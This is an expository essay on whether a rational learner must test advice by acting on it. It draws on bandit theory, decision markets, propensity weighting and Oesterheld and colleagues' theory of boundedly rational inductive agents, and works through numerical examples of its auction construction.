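# Must a Rational Learner Test Hypotheses by Acting on Their Recommendations?

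## Learning from the results of one's own choices

In many problems of repeated choice, a learner sees the result of an option only by choosing it. A doctor who prescribes one drug, for example, never sees how the same patient would have responded to another. Statisticians and computer scientists call these *multi-armed bandit problems*, after a gambler choosing among several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Research on them dates to the 1930s, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, and its original application was the design of medical trials that would harm as few patients as possible.

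Suppose someone recommends an option that such a learner has never taken, or took once with a poor result. Does rationality require the learner to follow the advice at least now and then to find out whether it was good?

A bandit problem runs in rounds. In each round an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses one of several options and receives a reward, here always a number from 0 to 1. How much the agent then learns about the other options varies. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, compares an investor, a shop and a news site. The investor buys one stock and can later look up how all the others did, which is *full feedback*. The shop learns a little about prices it didn't charge, since a customer who pays three dollars for a song would also have paid two. The news site shows a visitor one headline and learns whether the visitor clicks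 on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it left out, which Slivkins calls *bandit feedback*.

### Exploring and exploiting

Under bandit feedback, each choice earns a reward and also determines what the agent will know in later rounds. Earning reward and gaining information can conflict. To *exploit* is to take the option that looks best on the results so far. To *explore* is to take another option because it might turn out to be better. An agent that only exploits may settle on a poor option. Slivkins points out that an algorithm that always chooses the first option has no way to know whether the second is better. An agent that always explores keeps giving up reward for information it hardly uses.

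A *greedy* learner, which always takes the option with the best average reward so far, can settle permanently on the worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it averages 3/4. The learner begins by trying each option once. With probability 1/4, the better option pays 0 on that try, and the learner then takes the sure 1/2 in every later round, losing an average of a quarter of a point each time. A bad run a little later can have the same effect, so the risk is at least one in four. The problem arises because the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, not because it makes its decisions one after another. If it saw both rewards in every round, the better option's average would recover and the greedy rule would do well enough.

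It generally does not help much either if the rewards of different options are related in a known way, so that results from one carry information about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy learner can get permanently stuck on an inferior "decoy" option. This happens when early samples of the other options fit a mistaken model of their rewards, while the decoy keeps giving rewards close to its true average. The learner then sees no evidence against the mistaken model. Game theorists call a similar pattern among several players a self-confirming equilibrium.

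The usual remedies make the learner explore on purpose. The simplest is to pick an option at random in a small share of the rounds and the option with the best average so far in the others. The longer the problem lasts, the smaller that share should be. A cleverer method, called optimistic, uses each option's results to estimate a range of plausible average rewards, then picks the option whose range reaches highest. An option with few tries has a wide range, so the learner returns to it until the range has narrowed. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with taking the best option from the start grows roughly like T^(2/3) with random exploration and √T with the optimistic method, so the average loss per round approaches zero with both. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total losses are 10,000 and 1,000.

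Exploring is a good way to achieve a certain goal, but it is less clear that an agent who does not explore acts irrationally.

### Option A, option B and an adviser

Suppose option A pays 0.5 in every round, and the agent has seen it do so many times. Option B is also available in every round, but the agent has never taken it. An adviser recommends B and says it will pay 1.

A *policy* is a rule for what to choose in each situation, given what the agent has seen so far. "Take B once, then stay with whichever option paid more" is a policy, and so is the greedy learner's rule. A *fixed policy* never varies with experience. The relevant example here is "always take A", which gives the agent 0.5 in every round whether B pays 1 or nothing.

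The terms for describing the adviser come from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). In each round, a *hypothesis* names an option, which is its *recommendation*, and a reward to expect from that option, which is its *promise*. In the example, the recommendation is B and the promise is 1. In ordinary speech a hypothesis is a claim about how the world is, but here it is closer to a standing source of advice, which could be a person, a computer program or a rule of thumb. Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent relative to some class of hypotheses that it is willing to consider, for instance all programs that run within a certain time.

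Research on bandit problems has long included advisers, usually called experts, who only recommend an option. On the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld used chess to explain how hypotheses differ from these experts. Someone who knows nothing about chess has to choose moves while ten people in the room, one of them a grandmaster, call out suggestions. An expert would only name a move, but a hypothesis would also predict how much the move will bring, say 0.6 points in expectation. The player can then check that prediction against the results.

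A recommendation can also be right when the promise made with it is false. If B yields 0.7, the adviser was right to recommend it, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, but the promise of 1 was false.

In an ordinary bandit problem, when the agent takes A, there is still a fact about what reward B would have given in that round, but the agent doesn't see it. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, the only reward that exists in a round is the one the agent received. They set it up this way partly to allow for environments that react to the agent, such as those with other players who try to predict its choice. In such environments, it may not be clear what "the reward B would have given" means.

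### Bayesian agents, regret and myopia

A *Bayesian agent* starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and revises these probabilities as results come in. It then chooses the option with the highest expected reward. Whether it takes B therefore depends on its probabilities and expected rewards. An agent that gives the adviser a 10 per cent chance of being right, and expects no reward from B if the adviser is wrong, expects 0.1 from taking B once and 0.5 from taking A. The textbook version of this agent is also assumed to perform every calculation it needs, however long, and Oesterheld and colleagues set out to drop that assumption.

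*Regret* is how much more the best adviser in hindsight would have earned than the agent did, with the rewards on offer held fixed. In the simplest version, there is one adviser for each option, who recommends it in every round. Regret is then the largest total that any single option would have paid over all rounds, minus what the agent earned. If B pays 1, an agent that has taken A for 1,000 rounds has earned 500 instead of a possible 1,000, so its regret is 500, or 0.5 per round. If B pays 0.2, its regret is zero. Theorists who use regret as a standard ask that the average per round go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

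By the same measure, bandit feedback makes learning harder. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives guarantees for both kinds of learner that hold even if an adversary fixes the rewards in advance. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, his formulas bound expected regret per round at about 0.03 for a learner that sees every reward and about 0.13 for one that sees only its own. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so their ratio should not be given too much weight, but one would expect the bound to be higher under bandit feedback because, as Hartline notes, a learner that does not play an action cannot directly assess its quality.

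*Myopia* means judging a choice only by its reward in the present round. In the interview on AXRP, Oesterheld imagines a blue box that gives a high reward today but leads to low rewards for the next thousand rounds, and says that a myopic agent would still take it. Myopia matters for the example of A and B because the obvious reason to try B depends on future rewards. With 1,000 rounds to go, trying B once loses at most 0.5, and if the adviser is right, it lets the agent gain an extra 0.5 in each of the remaining 999. A myopic agent ignores those later gains. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues is about learning to choose well in the myopic sense, yet it still requires tests, so the reason for them must be something other than future gains.

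### The question in three forms

"Must a rational agent test the advice?" runs together several questions, and a person could well answer them differently.

1. **Must the agent ever take B?** It has a sure 0.5, a promise of 1, and no results from B at all.
2. **Must it keep returning to B after bad results?** If B pays the same in every round, one try settles the matter. If chance plays a part, one bad result means little: in the greedy learner's example the better option fails on its first try one time in four. And if B may pay differently later on, it is hard to name a number of failures after which the agent has seen enough.
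3. **Is an agent that always takes A irrational even if A is better?** Suppose that B would pay 0.2. The agent then earns as much as anyone could from these two options and has no regret whatever. But it would have gone on taking A in just the same way if B had paid 1.

The last of these is perhaps the strangest, because it raises the question of whether an agent can be at fault when no other choice would have earned it more. Someone who judges agents by what they earn will tend to say no, but someone who judges the policy by how it would have done if the world had been different could say yes.

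One answer is that a rational agent never stops testing. Oesterheld and colleagues hold a view of this kind. Roughly, their criterion requires an agent to keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts more reward than the agent itself expects. The tests may become increasingly rare, so that the agent loses less and less reward to them per round, but they never end. The agent must keep testing even a hypothesis that has done terribly because, as Oesterheld says on AXRP, it may only have had bad luck. On this view, an agent that always takes A can hardly count as rational, whatever reward B would have given.

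Another answer is that the agent should test as long as it expects testing to increase its total reward, and may stop when it no longer does. A Bayesian agent can use its own probabilities to compare the reward it expects to give up in this round with the reward it expects to gain from better choices later. This standard concerns average performance and doesn't guarantee a good result in every case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* defines a learner's Bayesian regret as its expected regret averaged over the possible worlds, each weighted by its prior probability. An agent that is nearly certain that B gives no reward may expect even the first test to lose more reward than it gains. If the agent is wrong about B, it will then never find out, but according to this answer it has not been irrational.

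One could also hold that testing is not a matter of rationality at all. On this view, rationality concerns what an agent believes and does given the evidence it has. Whether it should seek more evidence is a separate question about its aims and interests, or any duties it has to other people. Someone who holds this view can agree that trying B would be a good idea, and even call the agent incurious for never having tried it, without finding any mistake in its reasoning when it chooses A again.

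## Why advice can be tested only by following it

Anyone can check a weather forecast without acting on it. Someone who compares each evening's forecast with the next day's weather will know after a few months how good the forecaster is. On AXRP, Oesterheld contrasts predictions like these with advice to exercise more. If he ignores the advice, he will never learn whether it was right.

When someone is advised to exercise, the advice includes a prediction that he will be healthier if he does. If he stays on the sofa instead, he can't find out whether that prediction is true. Even if he feels worse a year later, exercise might have helped him, or it might have made no difference.

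For this reason Oesterheld and colleagues define a *test* of a hypothesis as a round in which the agent chooses, for any reason, the option that the hypothesis recommends. If two advisers both recommend B, one promising a reward of 1 and the other 0.6, choosing B once tests both. It is enough here that the agent can't see what reward B would have given in a round when it chose A, whether or not there is a fact about that.

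### Betting on mathematics

Oesterheld and colleagues took part of the inspiration for their theory from an earlier theory about beliefs, in which a reasoner can try out doubtful advice with almost no loss. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim that it has not had time to work out. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but someone who hasn't done the calculation should presumably give that claim a probability of about 10 per cent.

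"Logical Induction" uses an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The *traders* are simple computer programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. A trader that has found some pattern in the digits of π might buy the share in "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" for 10 cents, and gain 90 cents if the sentence is true. A slow proof process keeps producing theorems, which settle the bets. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum.

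The reasoner will see the same theorems whatever it believes, so it can test a new trader with a tiny stake, such as one cent. Orders that small hardly move the prices, so the reasoner's beliefs stay almost the same. A bad trader loses the cent, but one that doubles its money on 20 bets in a row ends up with more than $10,000, enough for its orders to move the prices.

Decisions usually have no equivalent of the one-cent stake, because the agent either takes B or doesn't. Even if it tests rarely, it bears the whole loss each time.

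Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that advice can be tested only by following it because decisions are all-or-nothing, whereas a probability can move by a small amount. Oesterheld thought the more fundamental reason was that the agent doesn't see what the other option would have led to. I think it helps to keep the two reasons apart because they explain different things.

A learner has to follow advice to test it because the result is otherwise hidden. The test risks a lot because the learner must follow the advice completely or not at all. A retailer with a thousand shops, by contrast, can try a new price in one of them. It still has to try the price to learn how well the product sells at that price, but it risks only a thousandth of its sales.

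Filan also asked whether the two theories might be equivalent, since stating a probability is a choice, say among 100 possible answers. Oesterheld replied that treating it as a choice works in theory but gives a weaker result. Suppose an agent that meets his criterion must say each day how much it would pay for a share worth $1 if a coin lands heads. It will learn to say 50 cents almost every time. But some hypotheses recommend paying the full dollar, and the agent has to keep testing them, so it will occasionally name a plainly wrong price, no matter how long it runs.

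One could instead take a logical inductor's probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails, for reasons related to claims about options the agent does not take. If the agent never takes option B, nothing settles a bet on the reward B gives when taken, whereas a theorem can settle a bet on a digit of π at any time. They accept that choosing at random now and then would avoid this problem, but do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

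### Paying experts for forecasts about options

Economists and computer scientists met the same difficulty when they asked how to pay experts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson had proposed *decision markets* for such cases. Experts bet on how each option would turn out, the company decides using their forecasts, and the organisers cancel all bets on the option it rejects. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that these markets can reward experts for lying.

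Chen and colleagues give an example. The forecasts so far put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. A last expert believes that the true figure for solar is only 1/3, and agrees about wind. The company will take whichever option looks more likely to make a profit, and will pay the expert for improving the forecast of that option. It measures the improvement with a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other. (Here the score is twice the probability the expert gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.)

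If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not improve the forecast for wind. If the expert corrects the figure for solar but also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit when it could have had 2/5. The false claim about wind does not reduce the expert's earnings because the company never invests in wind.

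To remove the temptation, the company has to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by the probability of the option it took. Suppose it takes the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If it invests in wind, the false claim lowers the expert's expected score by 0.32. The expert's expected earnings are then as follows:

| How the company chooses and pays | Honest expert | Expert who lies about wind |
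|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking option | 0 | 0.22 |
| Takes it with probability 0.9, ordinary score | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Takes it with probability 0.9, score divided by the option's probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the lie still raises the chance that the company chooses solar, where the expert has something to gain, from 0.1 to 0.9. Dividing each option's result by the probability of choosing that option cancels the advantage. An option with a one in ten chance counts ten times when the company takes it, so on average each option counts once, as if the company had invested in both. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the less likely questions carry more weight.

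They also prove that no scoring formula works in such a market without the random element. Suppose two experts agree about everything except an option that has no chance of being chosen. Both expect the same score from any given forecast, so the same forecast is best for both. Since they disagree, it can't be the honest forecast of both.

Each option's chance of being taken can be very small. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters need not know the probabilities as long as they trust that every option has some chance. But if wind has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the company must multiply the score by a thousand when it takes wind, and it must really be willing to take it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit to that when an option is bad enough.

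There are ways to avoid the random choice, but each has a drawback. Chen and colleagues show that a company can offer an expert a share of the profit and do whatever the expert recommends. The company then tests every recommendation, but it learns nothing reliable about the options the expert didn't recommend, and the scheme works for only one expert.

Hudson's scheme needs at least two experts, whom the company scores against each other. For each option, the company believes the most favourable forecast. If one expert claims that wind has no chance and a rival gives the honest figure of 2/5, the company invests in wind and the rival scores higher. In equilibrium, the company always takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. The experts are indifferent between lying and being honest about the other options, unless the lie is so large that a rival could profit by getting the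 company to take that option.

Hudson has the company choose an option on which the experts disagree, whenever there is one, to reward honesty about every option. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that every expert knows the true chances. If the experts make even slight errors, they disagree about nearly every option, and the company's choice no longer depends on what it wants.

That assumption limits how much these results can tell a learner. The expert in a decision market may hide their beliefs, while the adviser who recommends B may be sincere but wrong. In both cases, a claim about an option that nobody takes can never count against the person who made it. But competition between experts can at best bring out what they already know. If two experts share the same mistake about B and the company never takes B, their scores will not reveal the mistake.

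### What can replace a test

An agent can sometimes find out about an option without choosing it. In the simplest case, an investor looks up the prices of stocks she didn't buy. This can replace a test only if buying the stocks would not have changed their prices. That is reasonable to assume for a small investor, but a fund that buys a tenth of a company will move the price, so the fund can't tell from yesterday's price what it would have earned.

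The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues makes no exception for such cases, because it counts only rounds in which the agent itself chose the recommended option. An agent that could watch B yield 0.2 every day would still have to take B from time to time, as long as some hypothesis predicted that B would yield 1. The argument from unseen results can't justify this requirement for an agent that sees the results anyway.

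A more common substitute for following advice is to learn from people who have followed it. A man who wonders whether exercise would help him can ask friends who took it up. Someone still has to test the advice, but he doesn't have to do it himself. His friends must report accurately and resemble him in the ways that affect whether exercise works. He also needs to know why they started. If only the friends who were already healthy took up exercise, their good health afterwards is weak evidence that it helped.

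Old data raise the same problem on a larger scale, and the weighting that Chen and colleagues use for scores can sometimes solve it. For example, a clinic may have treated 2,000 patients with drug A or drug B, and its doctors mostly gave B to the severe cases.

| | Given A | Recovered | Given B | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild cases | 900 | 630 | 100 | 80 |
| 1,000 severe cases | 100 | 30 | 900 | 360 |

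Overall, 66 per cent of the patients on A recovered and only 44 per cent of those on B, yet B did better among both mild and severe cases. To correct for the doctors' habits, we divide each recovery by the chance that such a patient had of getting that drug. The 80 mild cases who recovered on B each had a 0.1 chance of getting it, so they count as 800. The 360 severe cases who recovered on B each had a 0.9 chance, so they count as 400. That makes 1,200 recoveries, or 60 per cent, if all 2,000 patients had taken B. The same calculation for A gives 50 per cent.

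The clinic must know, or be able to work out, the chance that the doctors gave each treatment to each kind of patient. The files must record everything that affected both the doctors' choices and recovery, and future patients must be like past ones. Above all, no chance may be zero. If the doctors had never given B to a mild case, there would be no recoveries to divide by the chance of treatment, and if they had given it to one mild case in a thousand, a single recovery would count as a thousand. An agent that has always taken A can't learn about B from its own past in this way.

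Calculation is the only substitute for a test that does not require anyone to have taken the option. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons we might be unsure what a computer will print. We may not know its input, perhaps because it depended on a coin toss, and then thinking will not help. Or we may know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, and then thinking is enough. So calculation can replace a test if the agent knows the rule that determines an option's reward, knows all of the rule's inputs, and has time to apply it. A simulation needs a model that is accurate about the untried option, where the agent has had the least opportunity to correct it.

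An agent often lacks the time to calculate which option is better. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Calculating that digit would settle which option is better, but it is probably far beyond any real computer. An agent willing to assume that the remote digits behave like the early ones could instead calculate some early digits, find that about half of them are ones, and take the sure 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does not require the agent to start with that assumption. The agent may bet badly on remote digits at first, as long as it learns from the results over a long series of such choices.

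## A precise requirement to test what promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues state their requirement as two conditions on how an agent behaves over an endless series of rounds. The options may change from round to round. For example, the agent may choose between A and B in one round and be offered a bet on an unfinished calculation in the next. In every round the agent chooses an option and also states an *estimate*, a number from 0 to 1 for the reward it expects. This estimate can be compared with the reward a hypothesis promises.

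### The two conditions

The first condition is *no overestimation*. The agent's average estimate over the first T rounds may be well above its average reward early on, but any excess must shrink towards zero as T grows. The total excess may keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than T. The condition places no limit on underestimates.

The second condition, *coverage*, concerns hypotheses that *outpromise* the agent, meaning that their promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent is said to *reject* a hypothesis in any round where this happens. Because "reject" refers only to this comparison, an agent can reject a hypothesis and still take the option it recommends.

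To go on rejecting a hypothesis, the agent needs evidence against it. It keeps a list of the tests it counts as evidence. The hypothesis's *record* is the total reward received in those tests minus the total reward promised. If a hypothesis promises 0.8 in each of three listed tests and the agent receives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the record is 2.1 − 2.4, or −0.3.

An agent covers a hypothesis in either of two cases:

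- it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or
- over the rounds in which it rejects the hypothesis, the record falls without limit, so that it eventually drops below any number one cares to name and stays there.

Coverage implies endless testing, though its definition doesn't mention it. One test can lower a record by at most 1, so a record can fall without limit only through infinitely many tests. An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in some class is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for that class.

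The agent need not test a hypothesis that never promises more than the agent's own estimate. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of 1/3 and a sure reward of 2/3, and estimates that it will get 2/3. It may forever ignore a hypothesis that recommends the 1/3 option and correctly promises 1/3.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, but it rejects nearly all advice, including advice that always proves accurate. An agent that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis without testing any, because no promise can be higher than 1, but it overestimates unless it receives about 1 in almost every round. To meet both conditions, an agent must raise its estimates to match the promises of reliable hypotheses and then earn enough to justify those estimates.

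### A bet on the digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this by turning the bet on a remote binary digit of π into a series of bets. In round t the agent chooses between a reward equal to digit number 2^t and a sure payment x, which varies by round. By round 50 the digit is more than a quadrillion places along. As far as they know, no one has settled whether any method can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

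Suppose that x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent can predict the digits no better than coin tosses, it should bet on the digit when x is 0.3 and take the payment when x is 0.7. That earns 0.6 per round on average, while always betting or always taking the payment earns 0.5.

The no overestimation condition alone does not ensure that the agent reaches 0.6. The agent could bet on the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which average 1/2, the same as its rewards.

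Now suppose the agent must cover the hypothesis "take x, and expect x". Half the time this is poor advice, but the promise is always right, so the record stays at zero however often the agent tests it. Because the record does not fall without limit, the agent may reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, its estimate is therefore at least x. The agent may not overestimate, so its rewards must average at least 0.5, the average of x, but it could still take the payment in every round.

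We next add the hypothesis "bet on the digit, and expect 0.49". If the agent can't tell in advance which digits are ones, about half of its tests will pay 1, and the record will rise by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 even when x is 0.3. The same goes for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. (We don't use a promise of exactly 1/2 because the record would fluctuate around zero, and it would be harder to say where it ends up.) So in the long run the estimate can't stay below 1/2 or below x. For our values of x, the estimates then average at least 0.6, and the rewards must keep up with them. If the agent can't predict the digits, this requires it to bet when x is 0.3 and take the payment when x is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

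Neither hypothesis recommended that policy, and each would have earned 0.5 by itself. The agent does better because in each round it has to match whichever reliable promise is higher. This lets a hypothesis specialise, like the one Oesterheld describes on AXRP, which makes a real promise about one special kind of problem only every 10,000 rounds and otherwise promises zero.

### What such an agent is sure to earn

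The two steps of the π example also prove the theory's main guarantees. The first guarantee applies when, in every round, some option is sure to pay at least a certain amount and some hypothesis in the class can identify both the option and the amount. A BRIA's long-run average reward will then be at least the average of those amounts. The proof is the argument about "take x, and expect x", which is that a hypothesis that promises only what is certain can never have a negative record.

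Oesterheld and colleagues read this as protection against schemes for extracting money. Philosophers have long worried about one such scheme, the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose. A BRIA that can always decline to bet and keep what it has will on average do at least as well as if it had declined. It may still occasionally fall for such a scheme, because it never stops testing hypotheses.

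The second guarantee covers options whose rewards depend on chance. If the rewards are independent of one another and some hypothesis can compute their expected values, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those expected values. In the proof, the hypothesis promises slightly less than the expected value, so its record rises by the law of large numbers.

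That law needs many tests. Suppose an adviser recommends the option from the greedy learner's example, which yields 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, and promises 0.7, slightly less than the option's average of 0.75. The chance that the adviser's record is negative is still about one in ten after 100 tests, but practically zero after 10,000.

Many tests are still fewer than infinitely many, but the difference sometimes matters little. Suppose an agent permanently dismisses a hypothesis once its record reaches −10. The chance that it would wrongly dismiss our modest adviser is less than 1 per cent. If it waited until −100, the chance would be less than one in a billion. So where the odds stay fixed and the promise leaves some margin, endless tests only make it certain, rather than nearly certain, that the agent won't wrongly dismiss the hypothesis. That seems a weak reason to call an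 agent that stops testing irrational. Endless tests matter more if an option that has done badly so far may later begin to do well.

A third guarantee extends the second to rewards like the digits of π, which involve no chance but which the agent can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues adapt an old definition of randomness. Given a limit on computing time, a series of rewards counts as random if no method within that limit can pick out in advance an endless selection of rounds in which the average reward differs from the stated mean. (As printed, their definition requires the total difference to approach zero, without dividing by the number of rounds. No series of zeros and ones with a mean of 1/2 could meet that requirement, because every round moves the total by 1/2. Their proof does divide, so they evidently mean the average.) A method within the limit can pick out the rounds in which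 the agent tests, so the rewards in those rounds can't be mainly zeros. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a second definition, under which no betting strategy within the time limit can win unlimited money.

The digits have to be unpredictable for the agent as well as for the hypotheses. If x is always 0.3 and the agent can work out digits that no hypothesis in its class can, it could test the hypothesis "bet on the digit, and expect 0.49" only in rounds when it knows the digit is 0. That hypothesis's record would fall by 0.49 each time. The agent could treat every other hypothesis that recommends the digit in the same way, take the 0.3 in nearly all rounds, and satisfy both conditions while earning far less than it could. The criterion itself does not stop an agent from choosing its tests unfairly, so the theorem rules this out by assuming that the rewards are random relative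 to the agent's own computing time.

### Why a hypothesis must make a promise

In a simpler theory, hypotheses would only recommend options, and the agent would follow the hypotheses whose recommendations have brought the most reward. A similar principle in the study of animal behaviour is the *law of effect*, by which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. Since situations rarely repeat exactly, Oesterheld and colleagues apply the law to whole policies. The agent tries several policies and makes more use of those that did well.

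They show that this can go badly wrong when the agent tries different policies in different kinds of rounds. In their example, the agent sees a few numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever number it picks. One policy is to pick the largest number. A worse one is to pick the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2.

Suppose that odd rounds offer 0.1 and 0.4, while even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent happens to try the first policy in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, it gets 0.4 each time from the first and 0.6 from the second. It then adopts the second policy for good and averages 0.5, when it could have averaged 0.65. The clinic's files on drugs A and B were misleading in the same way.

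Promises solve the problem by giving each hypothesis its own standard in each round. The hypothesis "pick the largest" can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. Even if the agent tests it only in odd rounds, its record is exactly zero, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent must therefore come to estimate at least 0.9 in even rounds, and it can earn 0.9 only by picking the largest number.

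A fixed timetable for the tests would not have the same effect. An agent could test one policy in the first two rounds of every four and the other in the last two. That would be fair in this example, but in another problem the rewards might follow the same pattern. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for every deterministic timetable there is a series of problems in which it favours the wrong policy. Choosing tests at random would avoid the bias, as it does in medical trials, but here too they don't want rationality to depend on randomness.

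The remedy works only for hypotheses whose promises distinguish good rounds from bad ones. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises 0.65 every time, which is correct on average. If the agent tests it only in odd rounds, the hypothesis's record falls by 0.25 per test, and the agent may go on rejecting excellent advice. To prevent this, the class of hypotheses must also contain one with more exact promises.

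### An auction that meets both conditions

A requirement to test every promising hypothesis for ever would be of little use if no agent could meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that one can, by describing an auction that takes place inside the agent. The agent lists all hypotheses in its class in some order, possibly an endless list, and gives each an account in an imaginary currency, which starts at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

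1. Every hypothesis bids its promise, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends. The winning bid becomes the agent's estimate, and the round counts as a test of the winner.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent obtained.
4. Every hypothesis, whether or not it won, receives a small allowance. In round n, the hypothesis in place i on the list might get 1/(n × i²).

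A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever it wins, and soon can't afford a high bid. One that keeps its promises breaks even or profits. On AXRP, Oesterheld compares the result to a competitive market. If rewards are predictable and there are enough hypotheses, some hypothesis will bid exactly the reward its option yields and just break even.

The allowance has to satisfy two competing demands. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total over time, so that it can always afford another test, but the average amount per round that the agent gives all hypotheses together must go to zero. The formula above satisfies both. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, but it grows so slowly that after a million rounds it is only just over 14. In that time, the agent gives all hypotheses together less than 24, however long the list.

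The first condition, no overestimation, follows from the hypotheses' budgets. Together, the hypotheses pay the winning bids and receive the rewards plus the allowances. None can bid more than it has, so none can go into debt, and the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the total allowance. These bids are also the agent's estimates, so over a million rounds it overestimates by less than 24 in total, or about 0.00002 per round, and the average keeps shrinking.

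To show coverage, take a hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting. Each time, its promise was higher than the winning bid, so its own bid must have been lower than its promise. That happens only when its account holds less than it promises, and no promise is higher than 1, so it had less than 1. Suppose that by then it has received 50 in allowances. On its tests, it must have paid over 49 more than the agent earned. It never pays more than it promises, so its record is below −49. As its total allowance grows without limit, its record falls without limit.

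The format of the auction isn't essential. The winner could pay the second-highest bid, for instance, and agents that satisfy the criterion don't have to use an auction at all.

The agent can handle an infinite list of hypotheses by leaving some out of the auction until later rounds, so that it runs only finitely many at a time. If each hypothesis runs within some time limit, the whole agent needs only slightly more time than that, though in general it can't run within the same limit. On AXRP, Filan was surprised at how little computation this takes, since he recalled that the published algorithm for logical induction takes doubly exponential time. Oesterheld explained that a logical inductor has to search for prices that fit all its traders' orders, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid.

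### Seven tests in a million rounds

The auction shows how much testing the criterion requires. Suppose the options are again A and B, and there are just two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 recommends A and promises 0.5, which is what A yields. Hypothesis 2 recommends B and promises 1, but B yields nothing.

In round 1 both accounts are empty, so the bids tie at zero. If hypothesis 1 wins the tie, it pays nothing, receives 0.5 and an allowance of 1, and can always afford its bid of 0.5 from then on. Hypothesis 2 gets an allowance of 1/4 in round 1, 1/8 in round 2, 1/12 in round 3 and so on. By the start of round 5 it has about 0.52, enough to outbid hypothesis 1. It bids all of it and wins, but receives nothing when B fails to pay and has to save up again.

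| Test of hypothesis 2 | Round | Reward lost so far | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 34 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 3rd | 249 | 1.5 | 0.006 |
| 4th | 1,837 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| 5th | 13,571 | 2.5 | 0.0002 |
| 6th | 100,274 | 3.0 | 0.00003 |
| 7th | about 740,900 | 3.5 | 0.000005 |

The tests never end, but each comes about 7.4 times as late as the one before. In a million rounds the agent takes B seven times and loses 3.5 out of a possible 500,000. The eighth test would come at around round 5.5 million. After seven tests, the record of hypothesis 2 is −7, although it has paid only about 3.5, because it promised 1 each time and had only about half of that to pay.

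If B had given a reward of 1 instead, the first test would have been decisive. Hypothesis 2 would have received 1 in round 5, bid 1 in round 6, and won every auction after that. The agent would also no longer have been required to try A, since a promise of 0.5 does not exceed an estimate of 1.

Suppose that B pays nothing at first but begins to pay 1 in round 20,000. An agent that had dismissed hypothesis 2 for good would never find out. The auction agent finds out at its next test, in round 100,274, and takes B from then on, but by then it has missed about 40,000 in reward. With this allowance, the wait for the next test can be more than six times as long as all the earlier rounds combined, so the agent may discover a change very late.

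The order of the list matters even more. If the hypothesis about B is tenth instead of second, and is true from the start, its allowance in round n is 1/(100n), and it can't outbid hypothesis 1 until about round 3 × 10^21. At a million rounds a second, that would take some 90 million years, during which the agent takes A and misses half of the available reward. The agent still satisfies the criterion, because both conditions concern only what happens in the limit.

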